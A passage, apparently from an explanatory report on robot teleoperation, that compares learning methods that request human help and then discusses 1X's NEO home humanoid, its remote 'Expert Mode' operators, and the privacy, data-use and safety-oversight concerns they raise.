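| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No game |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Well-chosen requests for help worked better than constant watching, even though the participants had another task to do. However, the arms were simulated, and a simulated arm can wait in a queue for help without causing harm. An operator needs time to understand the scene, as does a driver taking over from a Level 3 car. A real arm can usually provide that time by stopping, but stopping is unsafe if it has just tilted a cup of hot tea. It should ask for help before a step that it cannot safely pause, and show the operator a short replay of what has happened and a preview of its next movement.

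### Remote operators in people's homes

The American company 1X sells NEO, a humanoid for the home, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Chip.pl's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported in July that the first American customers should receive it by the end of the year. NEO can do basic tasks by itself. For the rest, a 1X employee can control it remotely, which the company calls Expert Mode.

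SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes how a session with an operator controlling the robot NEO works. The owner schedules the session, then admits the operator by voice or phone. The operator wears a virtual reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, at about an adult's eye height. Lights around NEO's ears change colour while the operator is connected, which helps people nearby tell who is in control. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a headset.

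NEO can still be slow and unsteady when a person controls it remotely. In an early press test, with a person controlling every movement, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

The main objection is that the operator, a stranger, can look around the owner's home. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can hear through the robot. 1X says it will blur people in the video and let owners put rooms off limits. SMARTmania points out that blurring faces does not hide letters on the table, and that a robot kept out of the bathroom can't clean it.

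1X also uses the sessions to train its software. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes this as a kind of social contract in which early buyers provide data that will make the robot more capable. The company says sharing data is optional, but an owner who opts out still has to let the operator see the room during a session, because the operator needs the video to steer the robot.

BGR reports that defenders of remote operation compare it to letting a cleaner or an electrician into the house. The comparison is reasonable for a scheduled visit by a vetted employee, but it is less reassuring about hackers, who could take over the cameras and hands of a robot that stays in the house. TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* reports that the programmer John Carmack thinks "remotely guided domestic services" describes such robots more accurately for now. Børnich says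 he wants NEO to become fully autonomous, in which case it would no longer need operators but would still need cameras.

The restrictions that protect privacy also limit what operators can do for safety. If an operator can connect only when the owner allows it, nobody at 1X is watching while NEO works by itself. The people at home would have to notice a dangerous mistake and stop the robot, even if they bought it because they have difficulty moving around.
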